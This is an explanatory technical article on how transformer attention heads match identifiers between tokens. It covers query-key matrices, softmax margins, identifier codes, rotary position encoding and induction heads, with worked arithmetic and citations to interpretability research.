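# How transformer attention tests whether two tokens carry the same identifier

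## What it means for attention to match identifiers

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, and its attention operation carries information from one place in a text to another. This is often a lookup. To work out what the program `a=1; b=-1; print(a)` prints, for example, a model has to get from the `a` in the last statement to the earlier `a`, rather than to `b`, and retrieve the number assigned to it. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) built test problems from programs of this form because the names are arbitrary. If `Q` replaces `a` and `R` replaces `b` throughout, the program still prints 1, because only the pattern of equal and unequal names matters.

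The model needs a way to test whether two places in the text refer to the same item. A place's *identifier* is the part of the model's internal vector that encodes which item that place refers to. Attention compares two identifiers with a dot product.

### The arithmetic of a lookup

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a learned vector that represents it. Every layer then computes something from the current vector at each position and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Different subspaces of it can hold different information. At the last `a` of the program, some dimensions might hold the name, others the position, and others information that an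 earlier layer added about the surrounding statement.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For one head, let $x$ be the residual stream at the token where the lookup starts, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the residual streams at the tokens it can look at. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defines a query, $q = W_Q x$, and for each candidate a key, $k_j = W_K y_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V y_j$, where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. The head scores each candidate by taking the dot product of the query with its key and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. (Without the division, dot products of high-dimensional vectors grow large, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would make gradients very small during training.) A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result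 by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. The head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Multiplying out the dot product gives the match score in a more useful form:

$$q^T k_j = x^T W_Q^T W_K\, y_j = x^T W_{QK}\, y_j .$$

The query and key weights affect the score only through their product, the query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. This matrix takes any two vectors and returns a number, and it determines what matching a head can do.

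Suppose that perpendicular unit vectors in some subspace represent the names `a` and `b`, and that $P$ projects the residual stream onto that subspace. If $W_{QK} = cP$, the score is $c$ when two tokens carry the same name and 0 when they carry different names, whatever else their residual streams contain. If $c = 5$ after scaling and a later `a` can attend only to an earlier `a` and a `b`, the softmax gives the earlier `a` a weight of about 0.993. When there are more names than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the margin between the scores of the right key and the best wrong key shrinks.

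The two vectors need not look alike for this to work. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single head on a task where they had separated the matching code from the thing to fetch. Each of 16 candidates had the form

$$y_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_i + \text{noise},$$

where $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are random codes and $e_i$ is one of ten labels, the payload. The vector that started the lookup carried the codes of one candidate, but through different random matrices: $x = B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2 + \text{noise}$. Two vectors with the same code therefore had no particular resemblance until the head had applied its query and key weights. The head still reached 99% accuracy in most settings. When it had enough dimensions for both codes, the matrix $B^T W_{QK} A$, which shows how each coordinate of the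 query's code interacts with each coordinate of the key's, had a strong diagonal. The head had learned to compare each coordinate with itself.

Separate weights determine what the head does with a match. Its output is $\sum_j \alpha_j W_O W_V\, y_j$, where $\alpha_j$ are the attention weights and $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream. $W_{QK}$ affects this output only through $\alpha_j$, and the product $W_O W_V$, called the value-output path, plays no part in computing $\alpha_j$, so a head can match on a name and copy a number. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the heads copy and write information along fixed routes.

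*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, tests this separation fairly directly. The model had to find the panel of an image that shows a requested shape. The study reports that transplanting the queries of eight heads from a run with a different request made the model answer with the letter inside the newly requested shape in 81.0% of cases. Transplanting the values from another image left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The values carried only the panel's location, which was the same in both images, while the queries and keys still selected the right panel.

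A language model reads the program from left to right, so its vector at the first `a` does not include the `1` that comes later. Matching the last `a` to the first would therefore not retrieve the answer. Some earlier head has to copy the name forward to the position of the `1`, where the last `a` can match it. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, also depend on an earlier head to do this kind of copying.

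### Keys before transformers

Systems separated finding an item from fetching its contents long before attention. A database looks up a record by its key and returns the other fields, and a book's index gives page numbers without any of the book's content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) traces the neural version to Kohonen's correlation matrix memory. That memory stores each pair by adding the outer product of its key and value to a single matrix. Multiplying a query into the matrix returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of the query with its key. Applying the usual scaling and a softmax to those weights gives transformer attention.

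*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network an external memory and called this kind of access content-based addressing. It also added addressing by location, because a variable can hold any value but "still needs a recognisable name or address". *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) let the key differ from the value. For example, the key could be "Blade Runner directed_by" and the value "Ridley Scott". With a hand-made knowledge base as its memory, the network answered 93.9% of questions about movies correctly, compared with 78.5% for an older design in which each slot served as its own key.

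### Three kinds of identifier

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In RASP, the test for matching identifiers is `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which marks every pair of positions that hold equal tokens. The token itself is the identifier here, so `a` matches `a`.

A head can also match on position. RASP does this by running `select` on `indices`, the list of position numbers. The original transformer encodes position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. Vaswani and colleagues chose this pattern because shifting the position by a fixed amount is a linear map on it. A query-key matrix that contains the map for a shift of three places back gives its highest score to the token three places earlier, whatever that token is.

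The remaining possibility is that the identifier is a label the model assigns while it reads. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the models tag each character, object and drink with an "ordering ID" that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Labels can also depend on how tokens relate to one another and not on which tokens they are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes three heads in a model's first layer that turn tokens into symbol-like vectors of this kind.

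The categories in the list are not fully distinct. An ordering ID is a label, but it is derived from order, so it is closely related to position. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) counts absolute and relative position separately and adds a category in which similar items share one symbol, which is coarser than token identity.

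Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish heads that follow position from heads that follow content in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They call a head positional on an input if shuffling the vectors among the earlier positions leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. They prove that the variance of a head's scores is at most the sum of its average squared departures from the two behaviors. A head that is both positional and symbolic therefore has zero variance and spreads its attention evenly, so it selects nothing. But the definition concerns only where the score comes from. A head that compares ordering IDs counts as symbolic because the IDs are in the vectors, and so does a head that reads a position pattern added to the embedding.

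### Pointers and shared identifiers

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, borrow a different distinction from software. A pointer is a reference to a location. In a transformer, token $i$ could hold a pointer to token $j$ by adding $j$'s position vector $p_j$ to its own residual stream, through some matrix that keeps it apart from the rest: $t_i + A_r p_j$. A shared identifier works as it does in a database, where two tables both contain the same customer number. Two tokens belong together if a fixed projection gives nearly the same result for both:

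$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_j .$$

Attention can test this second condition almost directly. With $W_{QK} = A_{\text{id}}^T A_{\text{id}}$, the match score is the dot product of the two projections, and if all projections have the same length, it is highest when they coincide. Wattenberg and Viégas took the idea from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which found that language models use vectors in a continuous subspace to mark which words belong together. The model confuses nearby vectors but distinguishes distant ones. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare these vectors.

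However, following a pointer also requires a match, because the head has to compare the stored $p_j$ with each candidate's position vector, again by computing $x^T W_{QK}\, y$. Prakash and colleagues describe such a hybrid, which they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of the same reference information. It places one, the address, beside content it may need later, and the other, the pointer, at the token that will need that content. The query and key weights then match the pointer to the address. In Wattenberg and Viégas's terms, this "pointer" looks much like a shared identifier.

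The two mechanisms differ in how they behave when the text changes, not in their arithmetic. If two items trade places, a stored position leads to the wrong item, while an identifier that moves with its item still leads to the right one. Wattenberg and Viégas left open how widely models use such identifiers, and suggested experiments with small synthetic models to find out how the basic process works.

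### Selecting a match and reporting equality

Attending to the right token does not by itself signal to the rest of the model that a match occurred. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so even when no key matches the query, the head still spreads its full attention over the wrong tokens. In RASP, by contrast, `select` can select nothing, in which case the copying step, `aggregate`, returns zero.

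The simplest task where this matters is same/different, which labels `AA` with +1 and `AB` with −1. Suppose a head at the second token compares both tokens by name. For `AA`, both keys match, so each gets half the weight and the output is the value of `A`. For `AB`, nearly all the weight goes to the second token, and the output is the value of `B`. If the values encode only the name, the output doesn't show whether the name was repeated. If they encode position instead, `AA` yields an even mixture of positions one and two, `AB` yields almost pure position two, and a later layer can turn that difference into a yes or no. Testing equality this way therefore requires a suitable value-output path and a further step. RASP has a separate operation for this, `selector_width`, which counts how many positions a query selected. Applied to equal letters in "hello", it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

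Altabaa and Lafferty consider this a design defect. They argue that standard attention uses a comparison to decide which item to fetch, then passes on that item's features but not the result of the comparison. Their alternative head passes on a vector of comparison results, plus a symbol that identifies which item they refer to. They object that ordinary transformers can learn relational tasks only inefficiently, with more data or more parameters.

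Both versions of the task can use `print(a)`. If the answer is one of two fixed numbers, as in the example, the model can classify the pattern of equal names without copying anything. In `a="dog"; b="cat"; print(a)`, however, the model has to produce "dog", perhaps without having seen that word in training.

### What theory, small models and pretrained models can show

A RASP program for a task shows that a transformer with suitable weights could do the task, and roughly how many layers and heads it would need. It doesn't show whether training would find those weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, given enough varied examples, training produces correct labels on symbols absent from the training data. But their proof trains only the final layer of a very wide network and leaves the attention weights at their random starting values, so it doesn't show whether a trained query-key matrix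 comes to compare identifiers.

Researchers can test for matching in small trained models because they know what the identifier is. When Lee and colleagues exchanged the codes of two keys inside their trained head, all the attention moved from one key to the other, while exchanging random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. Some tasks require more than one lookup. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) uses programs with 16 assignments, such as `a=1`, `b=a`, `c=b`, in which each match supplies the name for the next and a separate chain serves as a distraction. The weakness of these experiments is that researchers designed the tasks so that matching would solve them. Training can also push a model toward the expected attention pattern. One of Weiss and colleagues' transformers reached 99.9% on a counting task with the attention pattern of their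 RASP solution, but they had trained it on that pattern as well as on the answers.

Nobody chose the identifier in a pretrained model, so researchers have to infer it by copying internal vectors from one run into another. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts for this. One text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The other pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first. The model should now answer jam if that vector encodes "the second pair", ale if it encodes "Ann", and pie if it already refers to pie. The answer shows which identifier the model was carrying, but not which head compares the identifiers, because the copied vector is the whole residual stream at that token.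 Finding the head requires intervening on queries and keys separately, or reading the query-key matrix itself.

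## How a dot product and a softmax test equality

For a lookup to work, the right key has to outscore every other key by enough that the softmax gives it nearly all the attention weight. The margin this requires depends mainly on the number of keys. The largest margin a head can achieve depends on how the model encodes identifiers, how many dimensions the head has, and how position encoding changes the queries and keys.

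### Why equal identifiers score highest

We can write each token's vector as $x = (u, z)$, where $u$ is the identifier and $z$ is everything else. In Kawata and Suzuki's *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), $u$ is a unit vector that marks which document a token comes from, $z$ is the token's own content, and the query contains only a $u$, with zeros in place of $z$. In a real model, the identifier may lie in a tilted subspace rather than the first few coordinates, but a change of basis gives the same result.

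Now let the query and key weights keep only the identifier: $W_Q = W_K = \sqrt{c}\,(I \;\; 0)$. A query $(u, z)$ and a key $(v, z')$ then have the score $c\,u \cdot v$, and the other content drops out. (The number $c$ is a scale, and here it also absorbs the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) The dot product is related to distance by

$$u \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - \|u - v\|^2\right).$$

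If every identifier has the same length $r$, the score becomes $c\,(r^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|^2)$, which depends only on the distance between the two identifiers. It reaches its maximum, $c r^2$, only when $u = v$, so a matching key outscores a wrong key by $\tfrac{c}{2}\|u - v\|^2$, where $v$ is the wrong key's identifier.

The dot product test fails when the vectors have unequal lengths. Take $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$. A query for $a$ scores 1 against $a$ and 2 against $b$, so the head attends to the wrong token because $b$ is longer. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) stores memory addresses as vectors of bits and compares them by dot product. Its main text writes the bits as zeros and ones, but the test does not work with those values because 0001 has a dot product of 1 with both itself and 1111. If −1 replaces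 0, all the vectors have the same length, and the dot product of two $w$-bit addresses equals $w$ only when the addresses are equal.

One fix is to normalise the identifiers. Dividing $b$ by its length turns it into about $(0.89, 0.45)$, and $a$ now scores higher, 1 to 0.89. Transformers have normalisation layers, but these usually normalise the whole residual stream, which can make the problem worse. Suppose the identifier has length 1 at every token, while the other content has length 3 at the right key and 0 at some wrong key. Normalisation shrinks the right key's identifier by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and leaves the wrong key's unchanged. If the two identifiers have a dot product of 0.5, the wrong key scores higher, 0.5 to 0.32.

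Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this problem by letting each layer apply a linear projection to isolate the identifier before normalising. Li and colleagues point out that some newer designs, which normalise what a layer writes to the residual stream, don't need the extra projection.

The other repair leaves the lengths alone and penalises long keys. If the head subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$ from each key's score, the result is

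$$u \cdot v - \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|^2 .$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2$ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it, and the nearest key gets the most weight whatever its length. In the example, $a$ now scores 0.5 and $b$ scores −0.5. This requires a query coordinate that always equals 1 and a matching key coordinate that equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$. For words in a fixed vocabulary, the embedding can include that number.

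*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, gives a version in which the identifiers are plain integers. The query is $(q, 1)$ and the key is $(2j, -j^2)$, so the score is $2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (q - j)^2$. The score is highest at $j = q$, where it exceeds the scores for the neighbouring integers by exactly 1.

### How large the margin has to be

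Suppose one of $n$ keys matches and every other key scores lower by exactly $m$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the best score gives the attention weight on the match:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (n - 1)\,e^{-m}} .$$

If some of the wrong keys score lower still, the weight is higher, so the formula gives the minimum weight when $m$ is the margin over the best wrong key. Solving for $m$ gives $m = \ln\big((n-1)\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)$. For 1,000 keys and a weight of 99%, the margin has to be $\ln(999 \times 99)$, or about 11.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of keys adds about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, so a million keys need about 18.4. These margins are measured after dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so in a head with 64 dimensions, the dot products themselves have to differ by eight times as much, or about 92 for 1,000 keys.

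The required margin grows slowly, with the logarithm of $n$, but a head whose margin stays fixed gives the match less attention as keys are added. With a margin of 11.5, the match gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 keys, 91% among 10,000, 50% among 100,000 and 9% among a million. These figures assume that every added key scores as high as the best wrong key, as in a long context full of near matches. In ordinary text most wrong keys probably score well below that, and a thousand extra keys that trail the match by twice the margin take almost no weight.

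Fetching a single bit doesn't require 99% of the attention to be on the match. Yang and colleagues show that a margin of $\ln 8N$ is enough for up to $N$ keys, because the output is then within 1/4 of the correct bit and the next feedforward layer can round it. For 1,000 keys this margin is about 9.0, which puts at least 89% of the attention on the match.

Limited precision can also make the softmax behave like a hard choice. Computers round very small numbers to zero, so a large enough margin gives the wrong keys a weight of exactly zero. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this takes a margin of about 104.

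Many theoretical constructions, including those of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Li and colleagues, avoid the question by assuming hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small its lead. Their results establish which lookups are possible when only the ranking of scores matters, but a trained model with a softmax must also produce a large enough gap between the highest score and the rest.

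### Four codes for 1,024 identifiers

Suppose a model has to distinguish 1,024 names and represents each as a unit vector. Two copies of the same name have a dot product of 1. The *gap* is the difference between 1 and the largest dot product of any two different names. The head has to multiply this gap by some scale to reach the required margin. The table gives the scale needed to put 99% of the attention weight on the right key in two cases. In the worst case, there are 1,000 keys and every wrong key is a nearest neighbour of the right one. In the milder case, the context contains each of the 1,024 names once.

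| Code | Dimensions | Gap | Scale, worst case | Scale, each name once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,024 | 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Random unit vectors | 64 | about 0.46 | about 25 | about 13 for a typical name |
| Plus/minus-one bits | 10 | 0.2 | about 58 | about 35 |
| Points on a circle | 2 | about 0.00002 | about 610,000 | about 280,000 |

A one-hot code gives each name its own dimension, so the vectors for two different names have a dot product of 0. Of the codes in the table, it needs the smallest scale and the most dimensions.

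The plus/minus-one code is the name's number in binary, with −1 in place of 0, divided by $\sqrt{10}$ to give it unit length. Two names that differ in one bit have a dot product of 0.8. Only ten of the other 1,023 names are that close, which is why the scale falls to 35 when each name appears once.

On a unit circle, 1,024 evenly spaced points are about a third of a degree apart. The cosine is almost flat near zero, so the dot product of two neighboring points is only about 0.00002 less than that of a point with itself. This difference is roughly half the square of the angle in radians.

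For a typical name, a random vector in 64 dimensions works nearly as well as a one-hot vector in 1,024. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically deviates from zero by about 0.125. The 1,024 names form more than half a million pairs, so a few pairs have much larger dot products, and the largest is usually about 0.54. Only the names in those few pairs require the worst-case scale.

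Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many random dimensions guarantee nearly perpendicular vectors. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of identifiers, but the formula's constants are too conservative to be a guide at this size. For 1,024 names and dot products of at most a quarter, the formula gives more than 1,400 dimensions, while one-hot vectors need only 1,024.

This assumes that the names have distinct vectors. If two embeddings become identical during training, the gap between them is zero and no scale will separate them.

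### Dimensions against precision

The table shows that a code with fewer dimensions has a smaller gap and needs a larger scale. When $N$ points are spread over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks like $N^{-1/(d-1)}$. The gap is half the square of that distance, so it shrinks like $N^{-2/(d-1)}$. The first few extra dimensions increase the gap the most. With 1,024 names, going from a circle to an ordinary sphere raises the best possible gap from about 0.00002 to about 0.007, and the worst-case scale falls from 610,000 to about 1,600.

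Bigger weights can always produce a larger scale, but the scale also multiplies errors. Suppose noise in the residual stream changes a dot product by 0.001. At a scale of 58, this shifts the score by 0.06, which is small compared with a margin of 11.5. At a scale of 610,000, it shifts the score by 610.

Rounding alone can cause this. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, which is about 200 times the circle's gap. In 32-bit arithmetic they are about 0.00000006 apart, which is fine enough to preserve the gap.

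The integer code with the key penalty doesn't really escape the trade-off, even though it has only two dimensions and a gap of 1. It still needs high precision because its scores are so large. To tell 1,023 from 1,022, the head has to resolve a difference of 1 between scores of about a million.

The *layer-norm hash*, which Merrill and Sabharwal introduced, is an extreme case. It represents a number $x$ by

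$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\; 1,\; -x,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2 + 1)}} .$$

A normalisation layer turns the vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$ into a hash of the number $x$. The entries $-x$ and $-1$ make the mean zero, so the layer only rescales the vector to unit length. Two hashes have a dot product of 1 exactly when their numbers are equal.

Merrill and Sabharwal wanted this because a transformer that counts by averaging gets the count divided by $i$ at position $i$, so counts from different positions have different denominators. The hash removes the denominators, because $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$ normalises to the same vector for every $i$. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) also uses the hash to compare values at different positions, with no fixed limit on how many there are.

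The hash uses four coordinates for any range of numbers, but larger ranges need more precision. Its vectors lie on a quarter of a circle, with $x$ at the angle $\arctan x$, so larger numbers are closer together near the end of the arc. Li and colleagues prove that for whole numbers up to $T$ the dot-product gap is at least $1/\big(4(T^2+1)^2\big)$. For numbers up to 1,023 the actual gap is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve near 1. The softmax would need a scale of about 25 trillion to separate numbers this close. Evenly spaced points on a circle give a much larger gap at this size, but they require fixing a maximum in advance.

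The proofs assume hard attention and precision that grows with the length of the input, and under those assumptions none of this matters. Yang and colleagues note that considerable error builds up when a softmax replaces hard attention here. The hash is good evidence that four coordinates are enough for an exact equality test in principle, but trained heads seem unlikely to use it.

### How much a head can store

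The number of dimensions in a head also limits how many separate relations it can hold, but equality needs unusually few dimensions. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies a layer that must store arbitrary relations among $m$ items, for example that `a` should attend to `q` and `b` to `m`. Adler proves that the total key dimension, summed over all heads, must grow roughly as the number of relations divided by the embedding width, times a logarithmic factor.

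Adler then trained small layers on 64 to 512 items, each with exactly one target, using embeddings with a width $d_{\text{model}}$ of 16 to 64. Accuracy jumped within a narrow range of total key dimension, and the threshold closely followed $1.19\, m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$.

Splitting the same total among more heads often helped, even though no query had more than one target. With 256 items and 32-dimensional embeddings, several small heads reached the required accuracy, but a single head never did in the range Adler scanned. When there are more items than embedding dimensions, the items' vectors overlap and each relation a head stores adds noise to the others, so a head that stores fewer relations has less noise. At the threshold, the median head was 11 dimensions wide. The advantage persisted with softmax attention and in a full one-layer transformer with embeddings from GPT-2, an early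 language model.

The lower bound applies to an arbitrary pairing because the weights have to record which items go together. Specifying a one-to-one pairing of 1,024 items takes about 8,800 bits. The rule "attend to the token with your own identifier" takes almost none, because the same matrix $cP$, where $P$ projects onto the identifier subspace, implements it for every item, including items added later. For equality, the limit on head dimension therefore comes from the geometry of the codes, not from Adler's count of relations.

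That holds only if the head has learned the rule. It could instead have learned a lookup table with one stored pair per known token, which would presumably use up capacity at about the rate Adler describes. A head that matches on two features at once also has to divide its dimensions between their codes, and the codes can interfere with each other.

### More than one match

If $k$ keys out of $n$ carry the right identifier, they tie. Each gets an equal share of the weight, and their total is

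$$\frac{k}{k + (n - k)\,e^{-m}} .$$

The head outputs the average of the matching tokens' values, which is sometimes what the task requires. In Kawata and Suzuki's problem, every token of a document carries the same identifier and the model has to predict something about the whole document, so the head should average over all the document's tokens.

Document length then makes no difference, because the numbers of right and wrong keys grow together. With ten documents of equal length, a margin of 6.8 gives the right one 99% of the weight, whether each has a hundred tokens or a million. Kawata and Suzuki assume that the identifiers of different documents have dot products of zero or less. This guarantees a gap of at least 1, but the number of documents can't exceed the number of dimensions in the identifier.

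When a program assigns a variable more than once, averaging the matching values is usually wrong. After `a=1; a=2`, `print(a)` should give 2, but a head that weights both assignments equally returns a mixture, so it has to give the later match more weight. Yang and colleagues do this by adding a small term to each key's score that rises with its position $j$, such as a multiple of $j/n$. The term has to stay smaller than the gap between matching and non-matching scores, or a recent wrong key can outscore an older right one.

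Even then, the recency term reduces the margin. Suppose the identifiers have a gap of 1 and the recency term is $0.5\,j/n$. A recent wrong key can now score within 0.5 of an old match, so with 1,000 keys the head needs a scale of 23 instead of 11.5. At that scale, it gives the later of two matches 99 times the weight of the earlier only if they are at least 400 positions apart. For two neighbouring positions, the same preference needs a scale of about 9,200. Selecting the most recent match precisely is therefore much harder for a softmax than matching alone, although it adds little difficulty in the hard-attention proofs.

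### No match at all

When no key matches and all the keys score about the same, the head returns the average of unrelated values. If one wrong key scores a little higher than the others, a large scale gives it nearly all the weight, as if it had matched. At a scale of 58, a key that leads the next one by 0.2 gets more than 100,000 times as much weight.

One solution is a default key, which belongs to a fixed token such as a marker at the start of the text. Every query contains the same constant coordinate, and the default key's score depends only on that coordinate, so it is the same whichever identifier the query encodes. This score must be higher than a wrong key's and lower than a match's. Attention then goes to the matching key if there is one and to the default key otherwise. If the default key's value is zero, the head adds nothing to the residual stream when there is no match.

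This needs a larger margin than before because the default has to beat up to 1,000 wrong keys but lose to one right key. For 99% in both cases, the default should score 11.5 above the wrong keys and 4.6 below a match, so a match should score 16.1 above the wrong keys. Every match must also have about the same score. Identifiers of equal length ensure this, but the penalty on long keys does not, because it gives a match a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2$, which varies with the query. With that penalty, the query must also include this number.

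Merrill and Sabharwal allow the head to retrieve the wrong entry and check for the error afterwards. Their model simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape for memory, and has to look up what it last wrote at the current place on the tape. It may have written nothing there, in which case the head retrieves an entry for a different place. The head therefore copies the matched key's hash along with its contents, and the next step compares this hash with the query's. If the two differ, the model treats the current place as blank.

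Li and colleagues use a similar check for memory cells that a program reads before writing to them. One head tests whether a match exists, and if there is none, a feedforward layer substitutes the cell's starting value. Both methods also have the advantage of showing whether a match occurred.

### What rotary encoding does to a match

So far the score has depended only on the two vectors, but most current language models also make it depend on the tokens' positions, using rotary position encoding. This encoding divides the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$ it rotates each pair by the angle $i\theta$, with a different frequency $\theta$ for each pair. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

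When the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ carry the same identifier, a pair in which both have length $r$ contributes

$$r^2 \cos\big((i - j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score, where without rotation it would contribute $r^2$. For the fastest pair the result is close to arbitrary: the cosine is 0.86 at a distance of 100 tokens, 0.10 at 102 and −0.78 at 103. For the slowest pair it stays above 0.99 for distances up to about 1,000 tokens.

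So the score of a match spread evenly over all dimensions decays with distance. In a head with 64 dimensions and the usual settings, two equal identifiers 1,000 tokens apart keep only about 28% of their score. The two most similar identifiers in the random code above have a dot product of 0.54, so a nearby wrong key could easily outscore the right one. If the head confines its identifiers to the eight slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, a match at the same distance keeps about 87% of its score, but the code then has only 16 of the 64 dimensions. A head with rotary encoding can still match content, but it has fewer usable dimensions for doing so, and the trade-off between dimensions and precision applies to those.

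Urrutia and colleagues found that heads in pretrained models divide the frequencies roughly this way. They gave one of Google's Gemma-2 models 256 sentences that each paired a name with a color, followed by a question about one of the names. They then swapped blocks of text and checked, for each frequency, whether attention stayed in place or moved with the content.

Attention moved with the content at low frequencies and stayed in place at moderately high ones. At the highest frequencies it seemed to do both, which their theorem allows only when attention is nearly uniform. The same pattern appeared in models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. Heads as a whole were more positional in early layers and more symbolic in late ones.

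These measurements show a correlation between frequency and behavior. To test for a cause, the researchers trained a small model with a single head and a single frequency, which they set. When the task was to return the number attached to a given symbol, which is a pure content match, accuracy fell if the frequency was too high. When the task was to return the symbol at a given position, accuracy fell if the frequency was too low.

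In a third task, the model had to return the most recent of two matches, as in `a=1; a=2; print(a)`. It could not do this with one frequency, but could with two when one was zero and the other was small. The part of the vector with zero frequency never rotates, so it can test for equality. The other part rotates slowly, which slightly lowers the older match's score and breaks the tie.

Even the slow pairs rotate enough to matter in a long context. In the 64-dimensional head, the slowest pair completes half a turn after about 23,600 tokens. At that distance, it subtracts as much from the dot product for equal identifiers as it would add if they were close together. Model designers can lower the frequencies by raising a parameter called the base. With a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000, the slowest pair takes about a million tokens to complete half a turn.

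Urrutia and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. Men and colleagues found that lowering the base worsens retrieval over long contexts. Barbero and colleagues found that a larger Gemma model relies mostly on low frequencies. They then proposed removing the lowest quarter of the frequencies, which improved performance. Bowen Yang and colleagues observed that models without position encoding put more attention on the passage they had to find, then alternated rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding.

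## What can be built from equality tests, and what one layer cannot do

A single equality test fetches what is stored at the matching token. Often the answer is at another token, such as the next one. In other cases, the fetched item is only the name of another item. Heads can handle such cases by adding several match scores together, or by matching on something an earlier head wrote.

### The induction head, step by step

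Suppose a text contains "A B C A" and the model should continue the pattern. B followed the first A, so the model should predict B. Two heads in successive layers can do this.

The first head attends from every position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are. Its value-output path, a matrix $S$, takes the previous token's identifier and writes it into a subspace perpendicular to the one that holds the current token's identifier. If $e(t_j)$ is the identifier of the token at position $j$, the residual stream there becomes

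$$x_j = e(t_j) + S\,e(t_{j-1}) + \text{other content}.$$

| Position | Current token | Previous token, written by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start marker |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

The second head has the query-key matrix $W_{QK} = c\,S^T$. If $S$ reads only the current-token subspace and preserves lengths, the match score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

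$$x_i^T\, c\,S^T x_j = c\; e(t_i) \cdot e(t_{j-1}).$$

For the last A, this is $c$ at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. The head attends to position 2, and its value-output path copies the current token there, which is B.

The query and key have to come from different subspaces because the token to copy is one place after the matching token. If both came from the current-token subspace, the last A would match the first A and itself, and the head would copy A. If both came from the previous-token subspace, the query would hold C and match only its own position, so the head would again copy A. Elhage and colleagues say the central trick is to compute the key from tokens shifted one place back. They also mention a second method, which uses arithmetic on positions, for models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream.

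Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, write query-key matrices of this kind in a general form. Each term is a product of three matrices. The outer two determine which earlier head's output to read on the query side and on the key side, and the middle one makes an elementary comparison, such as testing whether two tokens are the same. For the induction head, the query side reads the raw embedding, the middle matrix is the identity on the token subspace, and the key side reverses whatever the previous-token head did to the identifier. (Musat and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse where the formula above has $S^T$, which covers heads that stretch or shrink the identifier.)

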